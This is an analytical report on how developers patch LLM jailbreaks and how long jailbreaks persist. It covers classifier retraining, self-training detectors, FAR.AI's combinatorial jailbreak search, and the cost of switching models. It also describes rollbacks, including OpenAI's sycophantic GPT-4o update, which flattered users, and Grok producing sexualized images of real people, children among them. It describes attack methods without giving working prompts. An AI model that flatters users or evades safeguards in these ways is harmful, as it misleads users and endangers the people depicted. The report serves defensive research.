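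The Sangfor results also show that a patch may work well on variants of one technique and still do little against a different one. Ming and colleagues measure performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. Before any updates, the classifier scored 58 on harmful requests disguised as mathematics. Five updates for other threats raised this only to 69, and an update aimed at the mathematical disguise then raised it to 97.

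### How a fixed detector falls behind

Piet and colleagues examined what happens if a developer does not keep updating its classifier. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted on which ones worked. Piet and colleagues used the votes to simulate which jailbreaks people would try each day, assuming that novices choose popular ones and experienced users choose those rising fastest in popularity.

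A detector was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent. The share rose because people moved on to newer jailbreaks that looked less like the ones in its training data, which didn't require anyone to attack the detector itself.

Piet and colleagues then tried self-training. People label only the first month's prompts, and after that the detector labels each week's prompts as harmful or harmless and trains on its own labels. With the threshold set so that the detector blocked 0.1 percent of harmless prompts, weekly self-training cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4 percent to 0.3 percent. Having people label every prompt would have done no better.

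Self-training worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to label each week's new ones correctly. If it labels a jailbreak as harmless, that error enters the next training set, and the detector learns from it. The method therefore needs enough human labels at the start. With only one week of them instead of a month, the self-trained detector could not get its false positive rate down to 0.1 percent. At a false positive rate of 0.3 percent, it missed 2.7 percent of jailbreaks, while a detector retrained on human labels missed 0.2 percent.

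### Finding attacks that look new

Self-training did badly on attacks unlike any in its data. Piet and colleagues tested it on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were absent from the 2023 collection. The detector caught 10 percent of one kind and 14 percent of the other, counting only the jailbreaks that produced harmful answers.

For such cases they developed active monitoring, which examines what a prompt does to a model and not what it looks like. It has three steps:

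1. A filter picks out conversations in which the model gave a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the harmful question from the rest of the prompt, which may be a reusable jailbreak.
3. The system combines that remainder with ten other harmful questions and tries them on a test model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, it reports a universal jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 51 and 79 percent, respectively, of the same two kinds of computer-generated attack. It caught 95.9 percent of the 2023 jailbreaks that produced harmful answers, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Piet and colleagues think this false-positive rate may be too high for the system to retrain a classifier without supervision, but that the system could alert human analysts.

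The method can start only after the model has given a harmful answer, so it shortens the period of exposure but doesn't prevent the first harm. It would also miss narrow jailbreaks, because these jailbreaks stop working when the system changes the question.

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes another way to decide when an update is due, using an alarm that goes off when incoming attacks as a group have changed enough to require new training data or a new threshold. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that searches public datasets and research papers on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and adds the jailbreaks it finds to its own records. This may help against techniques that researchers publish, but not against one that an attacker keeps secret.

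### Attackers who respond to the patch

Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either do not know about the detector or do not design jailbreaks to get past it. Their main dataset leaves out computer-generated attacks and attacks that take several messages. The 0.3 percent figure therefore measures how well a detector keeps up as popular jailbreaks change. It is very weak evidence of how many attacks would succeed if people were trying to beat that detector.

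A patient attacker might exploit self-training by sending many prompts that the detector wrongly accepts, so that it learns to accept more of them. Ming and colleagues keep a human check at the start of each update partly to make such poisoning harder.

The closest evidence on attackers who adapt comes from testers who attack a system again after each repair. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute looked for universal jailbreaks in the company's biology safeguards from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week. The institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI addressed some by retraining classifiers, but others required changes to the product or to how OpenAI enforced its rules. Retraining could not have fixed some configurations, because they let harmful material pass in or out without any check.

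By the end, the testers still found universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques, and their attempts set off so many warnings that an ordinary user would probably have lost the account. This suggests repeated patching can make attacks considerably harder even when the attacker responds to each patch, though OpenAI did not publish success rates before and after the repairs.

OpenAI has also automated attacks on its Atlas browser, in which an agent can read webpages and act for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model that OpenAI trained to hijack the agent. The attacking model tries an attack in a simulator and revises it based on the agent's response. When this model found a new class of attacks, OpenAI retrained the agent's own model against them and released the new version to all users. Retraining the main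 model can therefore be practical for a specific product, although OpenAI did not say how long it took.

This approach deals with adaptation more directly than rapid response does, because the attacks change whenever the agent changes. Even so, OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

### How much can leak through after a patch

A patch that stops 93.6 percent of successful variants lets 6.4 percent through. In the invented example used earlier for the exposure formula, a jailbreak produced 1,200 harmful outputs a day. If every attacker switches to variants after the patch, that falls to about 77 a day, which adds up to about 13,800 over 180 days, compared with 2,400 in a two-day exposure window before the patch.

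The result depends on how many attackers switch. The table uses the reductions from Peng and colleagues and keeps the earlier assumption that one harmful output in 10,000 leads to a grave outcome.

| Invented scenario | Harmful outputs | Chance of at least one grave outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two days before the patch | 2,400 | 21% |
| 180 days after it, everyone repeats the old attack | 864 | 8% |
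| 180 days after it, half switch to variants | about 7,300 | 52% |
| 180 days after it, everyone switches | about 13,800 | 75% |

The patch is still well worth having, since without it the same 180 days would produce 216,000 harmful outputs. But if everyone switches, after about a month the leakage exceeds the total from the two-day window. From then on, the quality of the patch matters more than the speed of the first response. Releasing the patch a day sooner would prevent 1,200 harmful outputs, while halving the leakage would prevent about 6,900.

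The example overestimates the harm if some attackers give up, or if the developer keeps blocking the variants that work. It underestimates the harm if someone discovers a variant that works as well as the original, which alone would add 2,400 harmful outputs if the developer took two days to block it.

### Harmless requests that a patch blocks

A developer can reduce leakage by lowering the classifier's threshold, but this also produces more false positives. If users send 10 million harmless requests a day, even a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent blocks 10,000 of them.

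In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, every method made the system refuse more harmless requests, though the increase for the retrained classifier was very small. This result may be too optimistic, because the harmless prompts used in training and in the test came from the same collection of chatbot conversations. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that a threshold chosen on one kind of harmless traffic may block far more or far less of another kind.

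In Anthropic's own test, for example, false positives on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9 percent to 21.5 percent after the update, or 36 more blocked questions in every thousand. The increase would probably be much smaller across all conversations, few of which concern advanced biology, but biologists would notice it. Anthropic thought training on more examples of harmless advanced biology could correct most of it.

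Sangfor's results support that remedy. Its original classifier blocked 67 percent of harmless prompts that used role-play, evidently because it treated the style as a sign of harm. The update included many harmless examples in the same style, and false positives fell to 1.7 percent while the classifier still caught about 98 percent of the harmful prompts. Training on attacks alone would not have taught it to distinguish harmless prompts in that style from harmful ones.

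Correcting an overly broad block can take much longer than adding one. Anthropic spent weeks loosening its biology classifier. In that time it had to define the permitted uses in detail, consult experts and confirm that the new version still blocked dangerous requests. Developers under pressure may therefore add restrictions faster than they remove them. In June 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers for new threats, and that it was working to reduce them.

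### Old faults that return

An update can also weaken protection against attacks that the developer blocked months earlier. A classifier trained mainly on new examples may lose some of what it learned from old ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which presents a classifier that updates itself whenever it encounters an unfamiliar attack, describes such forgetting as a common concern for systems that keep learning.

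The simplest protection is to keep the old examples and train on them along with the new ones at every update. Sangfor does this, starting each version from the same base model so that a bad update doesn't affect later versions. It releases a version automatically only if the F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has dropped by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. This worked well over six updates. The score for the first threat, harmful requests rewritten in classical Chinese, fell only from 96.7 after its own update to 96.2 after the last.

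However, the rule compares each version only with the one before it, so several small declines could add up without any single update failing the test. It also covers only threats the company already knows about. During the role-play update, an extra round of training improved the scores for all five threats the classifier had learned, but lowered the score for mathematical disguises, which it had not yet learned, from 73 to 69.

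Keeping every example takes more and more resources, but discarding examples carelessly can cancel the benefit of updating. When Piet and colleagues retrained their detector each week on only the half of the data it classified with the least confidence, it caught 97.8 percent of jailbreaks at a 1 percent false-positive rate, while the detector they never updated caught 98.0 percent.

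## How long known jailbreaks keep working

Developers often block the exact wording of a well-known jailbreak, but the technique behind it can keep working for months, sometimes on several companies' models. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how long jailbreaks last. The existing studies measure different things. One well-known figure, 240 days, is how long a prompt stayed online, and a prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working.

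### What can persist

A jailbreak prompt is a specific piece of text. A technique is the idea behind the prompt, such as having the model play a character, and it can be worded in many ways. A family is a group of techniques that work similarly, for instance by disguising the request. A shared weakness is a fault that lets one attack work on models from several developers. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) traces such faults to similarities in how different models represent text internally.

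| What persists | How to measure it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | Send the same text to each new version of a model | A filter that recognizes the text |
| Technique | Write new prompts around the same idea, with a fixed amount of effort | A defense that also covers rewordings |
| Family | Combine related techniques and count how many combinations work | A defense that recognizes the harmful request or answer under any disguise |
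| Shared weakness | Run the same attacks on several developers' models in the same week | A fix by every developer |

Each test needs many repetitions because answers to the same prompt can vary widely in harmfulness. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* compared ten answers to each prompt and found that nearly one prompt in five produced both the lowest and the highest possible harm score.

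Retests also give only a range for a jailbreak's lifetime. If a prompt works on March 1 and fails on June 1, it stopped working sometime in those three months. If it still works when the study ends, only its minimum lifetime is known, and an average that leaves out such prompts will be too short.

### Why the record is poor

Developers rarely publish the dates of their fixes. Even for Fable 5, AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* gives dates for the suspension but not for the repair.

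Researchers who report a jailbreak may not learn from the developer whether it still works. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes emails sent to Anthropic's user-safety address in April 2026 and again on May 20, which received no meaningful feedback. The research team then wrote to individual Anthropic researchers, one of whom answered and promised to pass on the details. OpenAI's support staff thanked the team and forwarded the findings.

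Retests in which an old jailbreak no longer works are also hard to publish, because the result is less striking than when it still works. The literature therefore probably makes jailbreaks look more durable than they are.

Even the published results are hard to compare. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that its team could not always reproduce the success rates in the original papers. Some studies count a success whenever the model doesn't refuse, others require a real attempt at an answer, and the strictest require an answer that achieves the harmful goal. A jailbreak could seem to become less effective over time only because later researchers graded it more strictly.

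### Jailbreak prompts online in 2023

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. They tested the prompts on six models, using questions that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Five prompts succeeded 95 percent of the time on both GPT‑3.5 and GPT‑4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

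Anyone could have copied the prompt for eight months, and it worked when Shen and colleagues tested it, but this doesn't show that it worked the whole time. The success rate also covers more than dangerous requests, because the forbidden questions included ones about political lobbying and legal advice, which the models were especially likely to answer.

Another experiment in the same study provides better evidence about whether jailbreaks keep working. After OpenAI released a new version of ChatGPT on November 6, 2023, about 71 percent of the prompts worked less than a tenth of the time. Shen and colleagues then reworded the most effective prompts. Changing 5 percent of the words raised the success rate from 47.7 percent to 77.8 percent, and changing 10 percent raised it to 85.7 percent. OpenAI had stopped most of the exact prompts, but people willing to reword them could still use the techniques.

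People kept their prompts up to date. Shen and colleagues found 28 accounts that had worked on jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine prompts each. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are obsolete. Piet and colleagues also considered the original labels inaccurate and relabeled the jailbreaks by hand before using them.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) uses archived copies of webpages from 3, 6 and 12 months earlier to measure how long malicious instructions for AI models had been there, and separately tests whether models obey them. The instructions worked in five of 800 trials on closed models and in 4.2 percent of trials on small models. Instructions that almost never work can therefore remain on a website indefinitely, perhaps because nobody has a reason to remove them.

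### Old jailbreaks on newer models

In *Dark LLMs*, Fire, Elbazis and colleagues (2025) tested a jailbreak that someone had posted on Reddit more than seven months earlier. It still worked on many of the leading models they tested, and their more general version worked on nearly all of them. When they told the developers, several didn't reply, and others said that jailbreaks were outside their bounty programs. This is good evidence that a jailbreak can keep working for months after it is published. But the paper doesn't name the models or give success rates, so it is unclear how widespread the problem was or whether any developer had tried to fix it.

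*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports a clearer case of an exact prompt surviving. Struppek and colleagues took a jailbreak shared on social media for the Chinese model DeepSeek‑V3.2 and tried it on the model's successor, V4‑Pro. It worked unchanged on every harmful request and took about 15 minutes of effort. V4‑Pro refused all the same requests when asked directly, so a test without jailbreaks would have made it look very safe.

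*REPRO* (2026) notes that attacks on older versions of Grok often worked on later ones with little change, although it did not measure how often.

Other models have improved more. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models, and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the model gave a concrete and complete answer to the original question. Newer models tended to resist better than older ones in the same family. Some small models also resisted well, but only because they couldn't follow the complicated instructions. A jailbreak that fails for that reason could start to work when the developer releases a more capable model, even if its safeguards are no weaker.

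The bounty operator 0DIN reruns its catalog of known jailbreaks on each new model. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, whose suspension cut the test short. These figures are 0DIN's own, and it also sells a tool for this kind of testing. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalog or the standard for counting a jailbreak as working, so the downward trend is more informative than any single number.

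### How the AI Security Leaderboard works

FAR.AI's leaderboard, from July 2026, provides the best current evidence on families of techniques and on weaknesses that several developers share. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested four leading models in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. The test had four steps:

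1. The team assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from papers, code collections and online forums. It rewrote most of them, because it expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts word for word.
2. It made 1,000 random combinations of these blocks. An experienced tester put together another 500.
3. It tried each combination on eight harmful requests per area. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72.
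4. It counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the full set in at least one area.

FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts. Three automated graders checked whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough harmful detail.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | From 500 expert combinations | Average cost of a random find |
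|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Expert guidance made an even larger difference than the totals suggest, because the expert's set had half as many combinations as the random set. On Grok 4.5, about 6 percent of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 percent of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 percent and 46 percent.

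The costs are averages, so the full random search cost roughly $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. They apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues also estimated that finding and confirming one reliable jailbreak in a single area would cost an attacker between $102 and $206 on Grok and between $307 and $581 on Gemini, excluding biology.

The search found no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore seems to overstate the result when it says a $58 attack on Grok extracted harmful information in every area.

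### What the leaderboard can and cannot show

Fable 5 and GPT‑5.6 Sol may still have universal jailbreaks, even though none of the 1,000 random combinations worked as one. That result gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 combinations would work. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, so as many as 300,000 could still work. The expert's failure is stronger evidence that the models are hard to break, because most of the same combinations worked on Grok.

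The test also left out attacks that change after each answer, which need more resources but tend to work better on well-protected models. In June, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 Models* (Franco, 2026) concluded that sustained automated attacks could still reliably break even the best models. That was before Fable 5 returned with its new classifier. FAR.AI tested the model afterward, in mid-July.

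In a sample that people had checked, FAR.AI's automated graders missed 23.6 percent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3 percent of the harmless or useless answers as successes. The true totals for Grok and Gemini may therefore be higher. However, nobody checked whether the dangerous answers were accurate.

Hall reports 91 working jailbreaks on Opus 4.8, while Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on the same model. These findings can both be right if many of the jailbreaks in 0DIN's catalog are narrow or concern less dangerous subjects, where developers spend less effort.

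The leaderboard is a snapshot, so it doesn't show how old each technique is or when it will stop working. However, Timm and colleagues compared two versions of Grok and found that the expert's combinations included ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer version had at least as many as the older one. This suggests that a developer can greatly improve protection in one area while the same families of techniques keep working in others.

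### The Minimal Standard

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the kinds FAR.AI tested can reliably obtain usable help with weapons or cyberattacks. To meet it, Timm and colleagues recommend several independent defenses, including filters on requests and answers, monitors that track the model's reasoning or internal signals, and tests that combine techniques.

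The standard is deliberately low, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to newer attacks. It is useful for judging how long known jailbreaks persist because a model that fails is behind what other companies already do, and its developer can't excuse the failure by calling the technique new. But reaching the standard may take much longer than any classifier update, since Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses.

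### Results on later models

Other organizations have used different methods to test models released since July. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. In November 2026, it was 1.4 percent for chemical weapons and 2.9 percent for biological weapons on OpenAI's GPT‑6.2 Astra, and 5.7 and 6.2 percent, respectively, on Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 of them at the 1.4 percent rate would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. But one harmful answer is much less useful to an attacker than a universal jailbreak, so these rates can't show whether either model would now meet FAR.AI's standard.

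Gray Swan also held a public contest from November 16 to 27, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. They broke the models' safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8 percent of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3 percent on GPT‑6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded.

Grok appears to have improved considerably. In July, F5 Labs (2026), the research group of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25, compared with 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. In August, F5 Labs (2026) ranked the new Grok 4.5 last. But in a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High ranks third with a score of 93.31. The attacks may have changed between editions, and nobody has shown that the newer Grok also resists FAR.AI's combinations. Still, the result supports FAR.AI's view that a developer with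 weak safeguards can catch up using known methods.

### Whether fixing jailbreaks uses up the supply

People in software security have long argued about whether fixing flaws one at a time helps. In a 2014 talk, the security specialist Dan Geer asked whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each fix removes a noticeable share of what attackers could find if a program has few flaws, but makes almost no difference if it has a great many.

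Researchers can get an idea of which is true from how often people independently find the same flaw. Suppose two teams search the same program, and let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of flaws they find and m the number that both find. The total number of flaws is then roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If each team finds 50 flaws and they have 25 in common, the program has about 100 flaws in total. If they have only one in common, it has about 2,500. The formula assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is usually higher than the formula gives.

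The main studies disagree about whether fixing software flaws reduces the supply and how often others rediscover a known flaw. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) found little evidence that years of fixes had reduced the supply. But Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) found that reports of flaws in the oldest code of the OpenBSD operating system declined over seven and a half years. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined about 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders find 5.7 percent of such a collection within a year. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used more than 4,300 flaws, largely from web browsers and phone software, and put the figure at 15 to 20 percent. Some of the difference probably reflects how many people were searching the same software.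 If rediscovery is now rising, as Anthropic reports, that too may reflect better searching rather than a smaller supply.

Nobody has published a comparable rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, but by a rough test using FAR.AI's counts, they are extremely dense. If 6 percent of more than 100 million combinations work on Grok 4.5, the model has over 6 million working jailbreaks of this kind, so blocking them one at a time would be pointless.

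However, those millions of jailbreaks all come from the same 67 building blocks, and many are nearly identical. Timm and colleagues correct for this in their second cost estimate by measuring how many blocks two jailbreaks share. If n equally effective jailbreaks overlap by an average share s, their effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1) × s).

With a hypothetical overlap of 20 percent, Grok's 385 expert jailbreaks would count as only about five, as would the 63 from the random search. Sharing a block isn't quite the same as exploiting the same weakness, but another result also suggests that the jailbreaks exploit the same weaknesses. On Grok and Gemini, the expert's combinations tended to do well in the same areas as the random ones, with a correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert was attacking the same weak points more effectively rather than finding new ones.

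It therefore seems likely that working prompts are plentiful but exploit a much smaller number of weaknesses. A developer gains almost nothing by blocking one prompt but could gain a lot by fixing a weakness that thousands of prompts exploit. This explanation fits the disappearance of Grok's biology jailbreaks and the decline in how many of 0DIN's old jailbreaks work on new Claude models. But these results mainly concern techniques that are already public. There is no good evidence that developers are reducing the number of available attacks that adapt to each model, and a determined attacker may use these instead.

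### When attackers switch models

Even a complete fix by one developer may do little if an attacker can use another model. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the costs of jailbreaking each model that is capable enough for the task, the attacker's cost is

C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ).

Suppose xAI had raised the average cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 from $58 to more than $14,000, the level that FAR.AI estimates for the two strongest models. An attacker could have switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro and paid $278, only $220 more than before. If Google had then made the same improvement, all four models would have cost more than $14,000 to jailbreak, but an attacker could still have jailbroken DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro with about 15 minutes' work.

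DeepSeek's model is a particular problem because its weights are public, so the company can't patch or add filters to downloaded copies. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety index, describes testing open-weight models without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker would run them.

Attackers have less reason to switch models if the weaker model can't do the job. F5 Labs found in July that average performance among the newest leading models ranged only from about 38 to 53 percent, a much narrower spread than in security. Models with similar averages can still differ widely in a specific skill, such as finding software flaws, so patching the most capable model may prevent attacks that no other model could support.

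An attacker who tries several models also spends more time and gives more companies a chance to notice. Some attackers can't switch models at all. Someone who wants to steal data from the customers of a particular AI agent has to attack that agent, so its developer's patch protects those customers even if other companies' models are still vulnerable.

For other misuse, a developer's own figures can make a patch look more effective than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jailbreak produces 1,200 harmful outputs a day and a patch blocks 95 percent of them. If half of the blocked attempts succeed on another company's model, 60 harmful outputs a day remain on the first model and 570 appear on the second. The total falls by 47.5 percent, but the first developer measures a 95 percent reduction.

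## Rollbacks, feature restrictions and withdrawals

A developer can respond to a fault without patching it by returning users to an earlier version of the model, switching off a feature, or withdrawing the whole product, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Any of these can end the exposure window before anyone has worked out what went wrong. Companies are reluctant to use them because they also take something useful away from people who did nothing wrong. In the two best-documented cases, ChatGPT in April 2025 and Grok in January 2026, deciding to act seems to have taken longer than the engineering.

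### What a rollback requires

A rollback depends on four things that the developer has to arrange beforehand:

- a stored earlier version that staff have good reason to think is better;
- control over which version each user gets;
- a trigger, meaning a measurement or type of complaint that staff have agreed is serious enough to act on;
- a person with the authority to order the rollback, including at night and on weekends.

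Storing the old weights is easy, but the system prompt and safeguard classifiers may have changed since the old model was in use. Engineers need to know either that the old model works with the current prompt and classifiers or how to restore the earlier combination. A company that runs the model on its own computers can choose which version handles each request. But a sudden switch may break products that business customers have built around the new version.

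Users also lose an update's improvements when it is rolled back. OpenAI intended its April 2025 update to make better use of memory and recent information, and the rollback removed those changes along with the flattery. If an update fixed an older fault, that fault comes back. Switching versions can also cause new problems.

### When the earlier version has the same flaw

A rollback works best on a fault that a recent update introduced, but most jailbreaks exploit weaknesses that earlier versions also have, often to a greater degree. For example, more of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7 than on Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had responded to a new jailbreak of Opus 4.8 by rolling back to Opus 4.7, more known jailbreaks would have worked.

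Rolling back to an older model could still reduce harm if that model is much less capable. In the formula for grave outcomes, the success rate q might rise while p, the chance that a harmful output leads to something grave, falls. That could be worthwhile if the newer model has a dangerous new skill, such as finding software flaws that its predecessor could not find. A rollback would do little about the many harmful requests that both models can answer.

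### The sycophantic GPT‑4o update

A rollback suited the GPT‑4o episode because OpenAI had a recent version that flattered people less. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the full rollback.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. A small group of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. No test in the release process specifically measured sycophancy. The company's researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on a chatbot, but their work had not yet been turned into release tests. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

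The user trial also had a flaw that a larger trial would not have fixed. It measured the update's success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had also contributed to the flattery in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on a test that measured approval. For the same reason, a gradual release might not have alerted staff to the problem unless they had also looked at something other than ratings.

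OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, in a longer account on May 2, it blamed a combination of training changes and added that the model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse. The expert testers who had doubts before the release had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI later called its decision to release the update anyway "the wrong call."

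OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week while somebody wrote a test for what was bothering the testers. Users would have waited a week longer for modest improvements, which seems much less harmful than giving a faulty model to hundreds of millions of people. Holding back every update that makes a few people uneasy would be impractical, because a company that did so would release very little. Many of those updates may turn out to be fine, though OpenAI has not published how often that happens.

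OpenAI has since promised that behavioral problems, such as sycophancy and unreliability, can block a release even when the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' judgment. The company also added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and promised to explain the known limitations of even small updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users had less reason to suspect that the model had changed.

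The rollback went well and is good evidence that a developer can replace a model used by hundreds of millions of people in about a day. It couldn't help anyone who had already quit a job or stopped a treatment because the model encouraged it, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone did.

### Grok's image editing

Switching off a feature is less drastic than replacing a model. In late December 2025, X began letting users edit images with Grok, including photographs of other people, without the permission of whoever had posted them. Users soon asked Grok to undress women and children, and its account posted the results publicly. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) describes a large number of complaints after the edit button appeared. On January 2, Reuters counted 102 attempts in ten minutes to have Grok put people in bikinis.

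*Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives a fuller timeline. Elon Musk announced the editing feature on December 24, and requests to undress people increased rapidly between December 28 and 31. By January 2, India had demanded a report from X within 72 hours and French prosecutors had promised to investigate; Musk's first response that day was a laughing emoji.

On January 3, Fatimah reported a post from Grok's account about "urgently fixing" lapses in its safeguards. Grok writes many of the posts on that account, so this is weak evidence that an engineer was working on a fix. The first restriction came on January 8 or 9, depending on the report, about two weeks after Musk's announcement. The second came on January 14.

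| Restriction | What it stopped | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 or 9 | Free users asking Grok's account on X for images | Pay for access, use the "Edit image" button, or use Grok's app or website |
| January 14 | Anyone asking Grok's account to edit real people into revealing clothing | Use the app or website; free users could still edit images with the button on January 15 |

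*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reported that critics found the first restriction insulting and ineffective. The restriction greatly reduced the number of images Grok posted on X, but Kotaku reported that anyone could still reach the tool through the "Edit image" button, even while Grok was prompting free users to subscribe. The Washington Times (2026) found that the button still worked for free users on the afternoon of January 15, although X had announced that only subscribers could edit images.

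The app and website stayed open, and people can generate images there in private, where outsiders can't count them. The fall in images on X may overstate the total fall, because some users probably moved to the app.

Rolling Grok back to before the edit button would not have completely removed the problem. Harrison Dupré cites an analysis by the newsletter Garbage Day, which found that on December 20 to 22, before Musk announced the feature, users were generating images of scantily clad people and then making the clothes transparent. The button seems to have made an existing weakness much easier to exploit with photographs of real people.

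### How many images the delay allowed

The best-known estimate of how many sexualized images Grok produced comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 percent, as sexualized. The same share of all 4.6 million would be about 3 million images.

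Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, made a separate estimate for the New York Times. They used AI models to examine 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. Their estimate of 1.8 million sexualized images is lower partly because it counts only images of women and is deliberately conservative. The researcher Genevieve Oh made a third estimate, of 6,700 images an hour, which covers a single day.

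| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of men, women and children | 273,000 |
| Conger and colleagues | December 31 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women | 200,000 |
| Oh | 24 hours on January 5 and 6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | 161,000 |

The CCDH calculation is sound, and chance has very little effect on the 65 percent with such a large sample. The definition of "sexualized" matters more, because it includes people in swimwear and doesn't establish whether each person was real or had consented. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualized images, and the number that harmed a real person is probably lower.

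The estimate for children is less precise because the center found only 101 sexualized images of children in its sample. From these, it estimated that the feature produced a total of 23,338 in 11 days, or about 2,100 a day. Chance alone could put the true total anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Each day of delay allowed roughly 200,000 to 273,000 more sexualized images. If X had imposed an effective restriction on January 3 instead of January 8, it could have prevented between 1 million and 1.4 million of them, including more than 10,000 of children. This estimate assumes a steady daily rate. The true figure may be higher, because the averages include some of the first days, when fewer people were using Grok this way.

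Stopping new images also did not remove the old ones. According to South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the center's sample were still on X on January 15. If the sample was representative, nearly 7,000 such images were still up. These images were public, unlike a chatbot's private answers, so anyone could have saved copies before X removed them.

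X could have measured the problem much sooner by checking a random 1,000 of each day's images. Staff could then have estimated the sexualized share to within about three percentage points, and would have expected to find about five images of children. AI Forensics, an outside group, did something similar. Its *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), published on January 5, at least three days before X acted, found people in minimal clothing in 53 percent of more than 20,000 images.

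### Halting a model and deciding to halt it

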